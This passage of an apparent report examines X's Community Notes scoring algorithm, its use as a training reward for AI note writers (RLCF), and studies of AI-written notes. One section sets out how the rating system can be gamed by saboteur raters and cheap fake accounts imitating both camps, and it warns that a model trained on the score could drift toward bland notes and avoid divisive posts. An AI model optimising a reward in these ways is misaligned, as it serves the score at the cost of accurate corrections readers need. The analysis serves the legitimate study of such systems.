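The judges' task also favoured typical responses. They assessed relevance (how well a response suited the prompt and the community's norms) and authenticity (how closely it matched the community's usual tone and framing). A response can match a forum's usual tone and framing without being one its members would endorse. Three experts per community checked 200 examples using the same two criteria, and the language models agreed with the experts' majority 78% of the time. This supports using language models to judge relevance and authenticity, but the experts' ratings do not show what members would endorse.

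The comparison with fine-tuning has another weakness. Both models learned from the same posts, so the winner's advantage came from its training method. Training on pairs might help by steering a small model away from clumsy text. In one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model repeats "I'm sorry" in consecutive sentences when replying to someone who is about to binge. A model that had learned to avoid such repetition would probably win more comparisons, even if it had learned nothing about the group's norms.

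Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", and describe it as evidence of how norms work in practice. They note that silent readers and people who have left contribute nothing to it, and that a coordinated group could manipulate it. They consider their method unsuitable for aligning models across a whole platform. They say explicit human supervision is still necessary for communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, or that have harmful norms.

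The method can fail when no candidate resembles past responses. In one case, someone had defended buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide from compounding pharmacies, which mix their own versions. A real reply warned that nobody could guarantee the product's safety. The two candidates produced for training were a confused question about a shortage of the drug and a definition of the keto diet. The definition became the preferred response because it had the higher density. A developer could discard pairs in which both densities are very low, but would then have no training signal for unusual questions, where people may need help most.

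### A decisive comparison

None of these experiments directly compares judgments with raw posts. ComPO's fine-tuned models learned from replies selected by votes, VASTU tests recognition rather than writing, and density can be calculated without any judgments.

A fair test would give several copies of one model the same threads and the same amount of training. One copy would learn from a random sample of surviving replies. The others would start from that copy and train on pairs of replies from those threads, labeled by votes, density or coin tosses. The coin-toss copy would show how much of any improvement comes from the extra training alone. To test moderators' judgments, researchers would need a moderation log, so they could pair removed replies with ones a moderator had reviewed and approved.

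Members, including people who read without posting, would then have to judge the results. They should say which reply they would want in their community, not which would be popular or sound authentic. Some should judge again after seeing the relevant rule and the reasons for it. The test should include many situations where common and approved behaviour differ, such as beginners' questions on a forum where regulars are curt with newcomers, because all the models may give similar answers to easy questions.

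Such a study would be expensive, but its size would be manageable. If members preferred one model's replies 55% of the time, which is about the size of the effects in these experiments, researchers would need roughly 800 independent judgments for an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split. Recruiting the right people would be harder, as Kumar and colleagues found.

Researchers could use the SHP data now to run a check on density that needs fewer resources. They would build one reference pool from only the preferred responses and another of equal size from only the rejected ones. If density predicted votes equally well with both pools, it would be measuring what people on the forum usually write. If it predicted votes clearly better with the preferred pool, it would be measuring some of what voters approve of.

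## How Community Notes scores notes and whose agreement counts

A Reddit comment's vote total doesn't show whether the votes came from a single faction or from all sides. Community Notes addresses this problem through bridging, which means scoring content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. X's volunteers, called contributors, rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To score notes this way, X needs to know which contributors usually disagree.

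### From ratings to a published note

X does not ask contributors about their politics. Its software works out who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings alone. It counts helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and fits this formula to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more or less generous rater u is than average. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, are positions on a single line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generous raters and shared viewpoints.

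X's decision depends mainly on i_n. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the current core rule, which requires an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. A note must also pass further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note can gain or lose its published status for two weeks after it is written.

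Two invented notes show how the rule works. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

| | Camp at +1 | Camp at −1 | Average rating | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 rate it helpful | 0 of 2 rate it helpful | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 rate it helpful | 4 of 5 rate it helpful | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

For Note A, the formula has to predict a rating of 1 from the first camp and 0 from the second:

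0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.3, so f_n = 0.5. For Note B, the formula has to predict 0.8 from both camps, so i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0. Only Note B reaches 0.40, although the two notes have the same average rating.

In this simple case, i_n is the average of the two camps' average ratings, minus μ. Another 800 supporters from the first camp would leave Note A's score at 0.3. Until 28 February 2022, X (then Twitter) counted only the overall share of helpful ratings and published a note if that share reached 84%, so it would have treated the two notes alike.

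The real calculation also penalises large values, so that a handful of ratings can't give a note an extreme score. The penalty rate is 0.15 for μ, i_u and i_n but only 0.03 for the two viewpoints. When approval could be due either to a note's quality or to raters who share its viewpoint, the software therefore leans towards the shared viewpoint. By Laprevotte's calculation, the heavier penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness. Adding both penalties to the example, with the raters' positions held fixed, gives these values of i_n:

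| | No penalties | Penalties, 10 ratings | Penalties, 20 ratings in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Note B would need more ratings to pass, even though most raters in both camps like it. Note A would never pass, however many ratings it received in the same proportions.

Oddly, a helpful rating can lower a note's score under this method. Suppose someone is so generous that the formula predicts a rating of 0.7 from them before accounting for the note's own helpfulness. A rating of 1 from this person is only 0.3 above the prediction, so it would pull down a note with a score of 0.40.

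Meta also uses a version of bridging on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features. Meta's *Community Notes* page sets the same basic condition as X, that people who disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), submitted to the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions, adds that the algorithm considers whether raters are likely to differ on similar topics. Meta asked the Board what it should consider when deciding whether to leave any country out of its planned expansion beyond the United States. The Board replied that it could not settle Meta's questions without detailed data on how the algorithm performs. Outside researchers mostly study X, because it publishes its code and ratings.

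### Who the raters are

An X representative told Canadian parliamentarians that Community Notes had 800,000 contributors (openparliament.ca). Applicants need a verified phone number and an account in good standing that is at least six months old. X admits applicants each week in random order. Reddit's moderators, by contrast, usually start a community themselves or join when its existing moderators invite them.

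People must rate at least ten notes before their ratings may count in Community Notes, according to *contributor scores*, a page of X's documentation. X also filters out raters whose ratings match notes' final status less than two thirds of the time, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that contributors need a rating score of 5 to write notes. Their score rises when they agree with the final results and falls when they don't.

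A small minority does most of the rating. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people. The most active 1% cast 23.1% of the ratings, and the most active 10% cast 61.5%. Bridging stops a large camp from winning by numbers alone, but the active members of each camp may still be unrepresentative of it. If the right-leaning contributors who rate every day are more combative than other right-leaning users, the software will treat their judgments as those of the right.

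The rule linking contributors' privileges to the final result, which X introduced in September 2022, may also change how they rate. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, reconstructed contributors' viewpoints week by week and found that the minority camp shrank from 41.6% of raters to 36.2% after the change. Its remaining members also moved closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. The researchers conclude that members of the minority camp had started to anticipate the majority's verdict.

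Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found a similar movement towards the centre a few months earlier, after X replaced its 84% rule with bridging. They interpret it more favourably, as a sign that contributors had started to judge notes across ideological lines because only agreement between the camps now counted. The movement also appeared among people who contributed both before and after the switch, so newcomers alone can't explain it.

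A contributor who starts rating opponents' notes as helpful might have become fairer or learned which ratings are rewarded. The ratings look the same either way, and neither study had a control group. This matters because agreement between camps is good evidence only if the two sides reach it independently. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority. In their tests, this weighting predicted unseen ratings better than X's method.

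### A second line of division

The formula gives each person a single position on a line, so who counts as "people who usually disagree" depends on what that line represents. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared X's estimates of these positions with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. They found that the line broadly corresponds to left and right, and partly to criticism of elites and institutions.

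Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough to represent viewpoints. They fitted versions of the formula with different numbers of viewpoint positions and checked how well each predicted ratings they had left out of the fitting. The typical prediction error was 0.377 with no viewpoint position, 0.309 with one, and 0.290 with two. Adding a third made almost no difference.

Notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine were furthest out on the second line. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two left-wing contributors might agree about taxes but disagree about whether a health ministry is a reliable source. If both rated a note on vaccines as helpful, X's model would place them on the same side, so their agreement would not count as bridging this division.

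To check that the second line was more than a label for certain topics, the researchers estimated each rater's two positions from eight other topics, then used them to predict ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine. The second position improved the predictions considerably, and more than the first did for both topics. But the second line found in this test correlated only weakly with the one they had labelled institutional trust. There is therefore strong evidence that raters divide in at least two ways, but "institutional trust" is still a guess at what the second division is. Part of that division may reflect differences between regions or languages.

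The second division is closely related to which notes X publishes. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second line but 11.7% of those furthest from it. The notes furthest from the centre would still have failed if X had used two lines instead of one, because the version with two lines gave them similarly low helpfulness scores. Some may simply be worse notes. The second line would, however, show that people at one end of it support them.

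X uses one line to avoid overfitting, according to its documentation, and expects to add more as its data grow. It would then have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divisions, which would block more notes than the present rule does, or across either one, which would let more through. In an interview for Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's designers gave COVID as an example of a polarising topic on which they wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful. COVID is one of the topics on which raters divide in both ways.

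### Comparison with a moderator's removal

On Reddit, a bot or one volunteer can remove a comment within seconds, and few removals get a second opinion. Notes published on X have a median of 57 ratings, so one person's mistake or bad mood has much less effect. X's public data also let outsiders recalculate the scores, whereas most moderation logs are private. This openness is limited because X keeps only its latest release online. The July 2026 release contained 55.7 million usable ratings, about a quarter of the number that Andreou and Sirivianos had downloaded three weeks earlier.

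Bridging also corrects for a bias that can affect removals. In the Ravelry debate group, for example, conservatives' posts may have been moderated more often because the liberal majority did most of the flagging. Requiring some conservatives to agree with each decision would have removed much of the majority's advantage, but it would also have taken many more judgments per post than a small forum's members are likely to provide.

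A moderator usually has to settle a difficult case, but X can leave a disputed note unpublished permanently. Published notes are therefore a more reliable record of agreement than a list of removals, but they cover much less of what people argue about. They also address a narrower question, since contributors judge whether a correction is useful and rarely have to decide whether a joke or an insult is acceptable in a particular community.

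### Why most notes never appear

Truong and colleagues report that X published 8.3% of the notes that contributors submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X published 8.9% of human-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and twice that share of AI-written notes. Most unpublished notes kept the status "Needs More Ratings" because too few people rated them for X to reach a decision, not because they were rejected.

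Laprevotte estimated how many notes were failing only for lack of ratings. He found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition of the core rule except the minimum i_n of 0.40. About a third of them, 178,783, would eventually pass if they received enough similar ratings. They were in the same position as Note B after ten ratings. But contributors soon lose interest in a post. Of the notes in this group that were at least six months old, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

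The other two thirds either were not liked enough to pass with any number of ratings or divided the camps too much. The system therefore withholds notes for two different reasons but gives them all the same public status.

Notes in small languages have especially few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the scoring rule itself did not seem to put Greek notes at a disadvantage.

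Truong and colleagues used simulations, in which they could set how helpful each note really was, to estimate what share of helpful notes X's algorithm fails to publish. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left at least 30% to 40% unpublished, and over 80% when raters differed greatly in how readily they rated notes helpful. These figures depend on how the researchers modelled raters, and the two simulations differed in more than the number of ratings. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that an unpublished note is unhelpful.

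### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger than that of notes X has already published. His rule keeps X's estimates of each rater's camp and generosity but drops the note's i_n and f_n. He instead describes each note by four quantities, measured separately in each camp: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of strongly partisan raters.

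One note beats another if it is at least as strong on all eight measures, meaning that it has no less of anything except opposition, and no more of that. The rule publishes a note under four conditions:

1. It beats at least five notes that X had already published, as they stood at the time of X's decision.
2. No note that X had rated not helpful beats it.
3. Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings.
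4. It would still meet the first three conditions after one more strongly negative rating from either camp.

Laprevotte's precedents can be about any topic, unlike the ones that helped the model Jev predict removals, which were comments similar to the one it was judging. A note on vaccines could qualify because it has stronger support than five notes on cryptocurrency scams. The raters judge the note's content, and the comparison shows only that X has accepted weaker evidence of agreement before.

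Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order in which they arrived.

| | Notes | Share of random raters' verdicts that were "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Published by both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Published by X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Published by the precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The last column comes from ratings that X collects by showing people notes at random. Laprevotte left these ratings out of his rule's calculations, so they are a fairly independent check on it. They suggest that the rule's additional notes were about as good as the ones that only X published. X later rated just 31 of them as not helpful.

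The extra notes would increase the number published by 39%, but about 85% of all notes would still never appear. For notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours. The average lead was 9.3 hours because X took a long time to publish some of them.

About a third of the additional notes no longer met the rule's conditions by the time X would have made its final decision. Removing them would leave 22,351 notes with a helpful share of 91.0%, equal to the average for the notes X published. The remaining notes would be safer for a developer who wanted examples of agreement.

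It's less clear that X needs precedents to get this benefit. Since late 2025 it has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte lowered the threshold in his reconstruction of that model, the notes that only the relaxed model added were rated 2.1 percentage points better than those that only his rule added. His rule did beat a relaxed version of the older core model. These results come from a replay, which can't show how contributors would respond to a new rule. His rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published.

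### The accuracy and balance of published notes

The notes X publishes seem mostly accurate, although much of the evidence concerns particular subjects. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and research by Saeed and colleagues in which contributors agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than they disagreed.

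There is less evidence that bridging made the notes better. Bertani and colleagues asked ten outsiders to judge 160 notes, half from before X adopted the method and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance. Bertani and colleagues nevertheless treat it as an improvement in their discussion.

Truong and colleagues also found in their simulations that some 30% to 40% of the notes the algorithm published were below the intended standard, even when raters were honest and unpolarised. Most of these must have been only just below it, since the published notes were on average 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication. The proportion below the standard rose to almost 80% when the notes themselves were highly polarised.

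Contributors tend to write notes that favour their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes had a viewpoint on the same side of the political centre as their author's. The core rule filters out the most partisan of these, and in Laprevotte's reconstruction the viewpoints of the notes that X published were centred near zero. But a note's viewpoint, f_n, depends on who likes the note, not on whose post it corrects. Notes with viewpoints near zero could still correct one party's posts much more often than the other's, either because that party's supporters post more false claims or because contributors check them more closely.

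Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that requiring agreement creates a different imbalance, because it leaves polarising posts without notes, including around elections, when a correction may matter most. A system can treat both parties equally and still fail to correct either on the subjects that divide them.

### Endorsement or a lack of controversy

How often X publishes notes on different topics somewhat supports the view that bridging mainly finds what nobody contests. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted about a fifth of all notes into topics by keyword. A higher number in the table's middle column means that notes on that topic divided left and right more sharply.

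| Topic | Average distance from the political centre | Notes published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

Contributors wrote 58% more notes about elections than about scams, but X published more than twice as many notes about scams as about elections. Someone who read only the published notes would get a misleading idea of what contributors most want to correct.

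A note is published only if people rate it as helpful, so publication is stronger evidence of approval than the survival of a Reddit comment, which may stay up just because nobody objects. Thousands of notes on elections and immigration have passed, but the agreement behind them may be narrow. People who disagree about immigration could still agree that a photograph of a crowded border crossing is ten years old and that a note saying so is useful. They would be endorsing a standard of accuracy without agreeing about policy.

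The core rule also doesn't require a majority in each camp to rate a note as helpful. Suppose all 40 raters at +1 rate a note as helpful, and so do 12 of 40 raters at −1. With the penalties included, i_n would be just over 0.40 and f_n about 0.34, so the note would meet both of the main conditions although 70% of one camp had rejected it. The result depends on how far apart the software places the raters. If it placed them at +0.5 and −0.5, f_n would be above 0.5 and the note would fail. Even with the raters at +1 and −1, X's further checks might stop the note.

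People who don't form a political side of their own get no such protection. If 3% of raters on each side were wheelchair users who all found a note about accessible housing misleading, and everyone else approved of it, the note would pass easily. The model measures disagreement between left and right, so it would treat theirs as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument for giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm applies here too, since balancing the two political sides doesn't give them that weight.

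The ratings that X collects at random are the best evidence that approval extends beyond the people who chose to rate a note. Of the random ratings that gave a clear verdict on published notes, 91% were "helpful". Research by Drolsbach and colleagues, which Laprevotte also cites, found that users trusted notes more than unexplained warning labels, largely because notes explain what is wrong with a post. Both findings suggest that many people would support a typical published note if they saw it and the reasons for it, which is close to the definition of an endorsed norm.

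That support applies to the notes X has published, and can't be extended to the standard as a whole. Nobody has asked contributors whether they accept a rule that leaves nine notes in ten unpublished, including many that both camps seemed to like. Half of the raters might have rejected an unpublished note, or hardly anyone might have read it, so its status is as little evidence of what people endorse as the presence of a Reddit comment that no moderator reviewed.

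## Note ratings as a training reward, and how they can be gamed

A note's score, i_n, measures how far approval of it extends across X's two camps. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using this score to train a model to write notes, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Three of them work on Community Notes at X.

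### The proposed loop

In their plan, people and language models both write notes, but only people rate them. The ratings then improve the models:

1. A model reads a post that may be misleading, searches for evidence and drafts a note.
2. Contributors rate the note alongside notes by people, and X's usual formula decides whether to publish it.
3. The developer trains a reward model on many such ratings, so that it can predict how different types of rater would respond to a new draft.
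4. A program combines these predictions into an expected i_n.
5. Training makes drafts with a high expected i_n more likely, and the updated model writes the next notes.

The reward model is necessary because training requires scores for far more drafts than volunteers could read.

Suppose that μ is 0.2 and raters' viewpoints are either +1 or −1. The reward model predicts that a sharply worded draft will get an average rating of 0.9 from raters at +1 and 0.3 from raters at −1, and that a drier draft will get 0.75 from both. Ignoring penalties, the expected i_n is 0.40 for the sharp draft and 0.55 for the dry one, so RLCF would favour the dry one. If 80% of raters were at +1, the sharp draft would have the higher average rating, at 0.78 compared with 0.75, so a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would favour it instead.

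Developers usually train reward models on the choices of a small group of paid annotators, who compare two answers at a time. RLCF would use ratings from a much larger group of volunteers, who rate notes on real posts, and it would keep the camps separate until the fourth step. An advantage of paid annotators is that a developer can assign them examples. Volunteers mostly choose what to rate, so the larger group is not necessarily more representative.

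### What X has built

The first two steps already exist. X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, through an interface that lets outsiders connect their own programs. In the early months, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to a Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by mid-November one bot had written 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor over that period. In May 2026 the news site Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of X's notes.

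X itself ran most of the successful bots. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's system, the Community Writer, which wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. In September its six accounts wrote 55% of published notes, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. By then X was publishing 86% more notes a day than before it allowed AI writers.

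DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power it had given to users. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but they can only choose from what writers propose.

It is less clear how much of the training loop exists. One of the Community Writer's two writing models is CN Grok, a version of the language model Grok further trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say this training used information about what people had found helpful, but do not specify a reward or training method. X has also trained models to predict whether a note will succeed. The Community Writer uses one to choose the best of up to three drafts from each writing model, and another to reject weak drafts.

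These models already select strongly for Community Writer notes that raters will like. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, and its filters discarded about five in six before any contributor read them. It submitted the other 40,000 or so, of which X published about 3,600.

Researchers have built other parts of the loop. Supernotes, an earlier system that Li and colleagues compare to their proposed reward model, merges several proposed notes into one and uses a trained model to score the result. Its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on X. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a reward model and a second model under the name RLCF, but used scientific citations as the community's feedback. Like training on votes, this rewards popularity rather than agreement between camps.

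Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete loop with i_n as the reward. Outside developers would need X's cooperation to run one, because X releases its ratings for research but prohibits others from using its content to train foundation or frontier models. X can still use the volunteers' ratings to improve its own models.

### How AI-written notes compare with human ones

The most careful comparison, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), tested an AI writer with no special training on ratings. Li and Bakker ran the writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, with Grok searching for evidence and GPT-5-mini writing the notes. They used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 of these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

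X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and their notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. X's formula holds back notes with few ratings, so the difference in publication rates doesn't show that the human notes were better.

Raters modestly favoured the AI notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters gave them about 0.10 more than human notes. By the same estimate, the advantage among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01, though Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on a post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

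The AI writer's most distinctive fault was correcting things that needed no correction. Among ratings that expressed reservations about a note, 37% of those for AI notes marked the note as unnecessary, compared with 26% of those for human notes. The AI writer had often treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

The Community Writer looks efficient in X's own figures, which show that it produced 52% of published notes while using 22% of contributors' ratings. It uses fewer ratings partly because notes that start badly are deleted. When DiResta and her colleagues included deleted notes, about 9% of the Community Writer's notes had succeeded, a rate similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

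Feedback can also improve a single note without training. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which it revises after contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Revision generally made notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the main claim. Unlike i_n, a suggestion can identify what is wrong with a note. But X published collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and a shortage of participants seems to be a major reason.

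### Raters who vote down good notes

If i_n determines both what X publishes and what a model learns, people have more reason to manipulate it. In simulations from November 2025, Truong and colleagues tested how many dishonest raters X's algorithm could withstand. They simulated 10,750 people rating 20,000 notes, with ratings distributed as unevenly as they are on X. Some of these people were saboteurs, who rated a note unhelpful whenever they thought it was good enough to publish.

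When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The saboteurs did not need to coordinate. If they did this only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to have the same effect.

X filters out raters who often disagree with notes' final status, which should catch saboteurs. In the simulations, the filter worked while saboteurs were a small minority of raters. Above about 12%, they changed the final status of so many notes that their own ratings matched it, and the filter stopped removing them.

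Other saboteurs attacked only notes that leaned towards one political side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they blocked all the helpful notes on that side and left the other side's notes almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, saboteurs could block 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of raters.

More than a million people have rated notes on X, so 12% of them would be over 120,000 people. A much smaller group of very active accounts might do similar damage, unless X's other defences caught them. The researchers chose saboteurs at random, so the 12% of raters who were saboteurs cast roughly 12% of the ratings, but X's most active raters cast far more than their share.

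### Accounts that imitate both camps

Getting one bad note published could take far fewer accounts. Researchers from Stanford and X analysed such an attack in *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, July 2026). The attack works because X infers people's viewpoints from their ratings alone. The attacker first uses several accounts to rate other notes so that the accounts appear to belong to different camps. The accounts then all support the same note, and the formula counts this as agreement between opponents.

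In a simulation, 100 fake accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up with viewpoints spread between −0.4 and 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would raise i_n above 0.40 for each note less than two weeks old in X's January 2025 data. The table shows the percentage of these notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes with an i_n below | Fake accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and 1 |
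|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is that an attacker could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. That figure assumes the wider range of viewpoints, which the fake accounts did not reach in the simulation, so 7.0% is better supported. The last row also includes good notes that would have passed the threshold anyway with a few more honest ratings.

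Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack with ten accounts would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers. They also find that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The formula in effect fits a line relating raters' viewpoints to their ratings, and i_n depends on the line's height at the centre. If moderately left-wing raters all like a note and someone further left rates it "not helpful", the line slopes upwards towards the right and its height at the centre rises, even though nobody there has rated the note.

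Neither study tested X's full system. Truong and colleagues modelled the core formula and the filter for unreliable raters, while Selvam and colleagues analysed only the core formula. Both calculations left out several of X's defences:

- X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. It can drop their ratings or check how much a note's score depends on them.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then score too low must collect more ratings.
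- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line.
- It holds back some provisionally helpful notes while it collects more ratings.
- It uses the tags that raters attach to notes to identify inaccurate or abusive ones.

Requiring ratings from both sides would hardly slow this attack, because the fake accounts already appear to be on both sides. Searching for similar rating patterns should be more effective, particularly if an attacker reuses the same accounts.

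As a result of the research, X also now calculates a separate score from ratings it requests from contributors, and blocks a note if this score differs too much from the usual one. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asked 1% of accounts about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, costing roughly $3,000 per note.

The paper doesn't report how the attack would perform against all these defences together. The new defence only blocks notes, so it would not restore a good note that saboteurs had voted down. The paper discloses that four of its seven authors work on Community Notes and that a fifth was an intern there.

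Defences designed to protect decisions about which notes to publish may not be enough to protect a training reward. An attacker could slightly raise the scores of many notes without getting any of them published, and a model trained on i_n would still learn from the change. A developer could reduce this risk by training only on ratings that X requested from a random sample of contributors.

### Bland wording and avoided subjects

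Training on ratings could cause problems even if the ratings are honest. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise i_n might settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or a different approach to the subject, and learning from the variety in human notes.

The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study were more neutral than the human notes but still substantive. Among ratings that expressed reservations, 15% called the AI note argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. The AI notes averaged 36 words, compared with 27 for human notes, and cited more sources. Neutral wording is also usually a virtue in a factual correction. But the AI writer wasn't trained on i_n, so its notes aren't evidence of how such training would affect a model's style.

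Optimising for agreement could have a larger effect on which posts receive notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating the results. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. Both people and bots wrote notes about it, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear. A model rewarded for i_n would learn not to write notes on such posts.

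The Community Writer already filters out posts on which it expects notes to fail. Its largest feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a human note had succeeded, but only 55.8% remained after this filter. The filter therefore discarded about a quarter of the feed's posts on which people had reached agreement.

X's quotas encourage other AI writers to be selective too. A writer with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, while one with a 20% rate can submit 500. X calculates this rate by subtracting notes judged unhelpful from those judged helpful, and ignores most notes with few ratings. Notes about elections pass much less often than notes about scams, so a bot that specialised in elections would probably have a much smaller quota than an equally accurate bot that specialised in scams.

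People can write notes on some of the posts that the bots skip. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with a published note had no AI-written proposal. But human notes need the same agreement between camps to be published, so they can't cover subjects on which the camps won't agree.

### Too many notes for the raters

Li and colleagues also foresaw that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate. They suggest grouping similar notes and showing raters only a few different ones, or reusing approved notes when the same claim appears elsewhere.

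X has mainly responded by limiting what AI writers can submit. New writers must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before contributors see their work, and the quotas then apply. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating. About 88% of all notes still lack enough ratings for a decision, a share that DiResta and her colleagues say has been fairly stable for three years. So AI writers don't seem to have increased that share, but they haven't reduced it either.

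The Community Writer also saves raters' time by deleting its own unpromising notes. It checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after five ratings, or after three if the note looks very likely to fail. This gives the first few raters a lot of influence, although the calculation takes their viewpoints into account. Mistakes are hard to detect because contributors can no longer rate a deleted note.

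AI notes may also discourage people from writing their own. Among posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written proposals. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. But some people may never have seen the post, or may have given up competing with a faster writer. Contributors were also already leaving before AI writers arrived. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of contributors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

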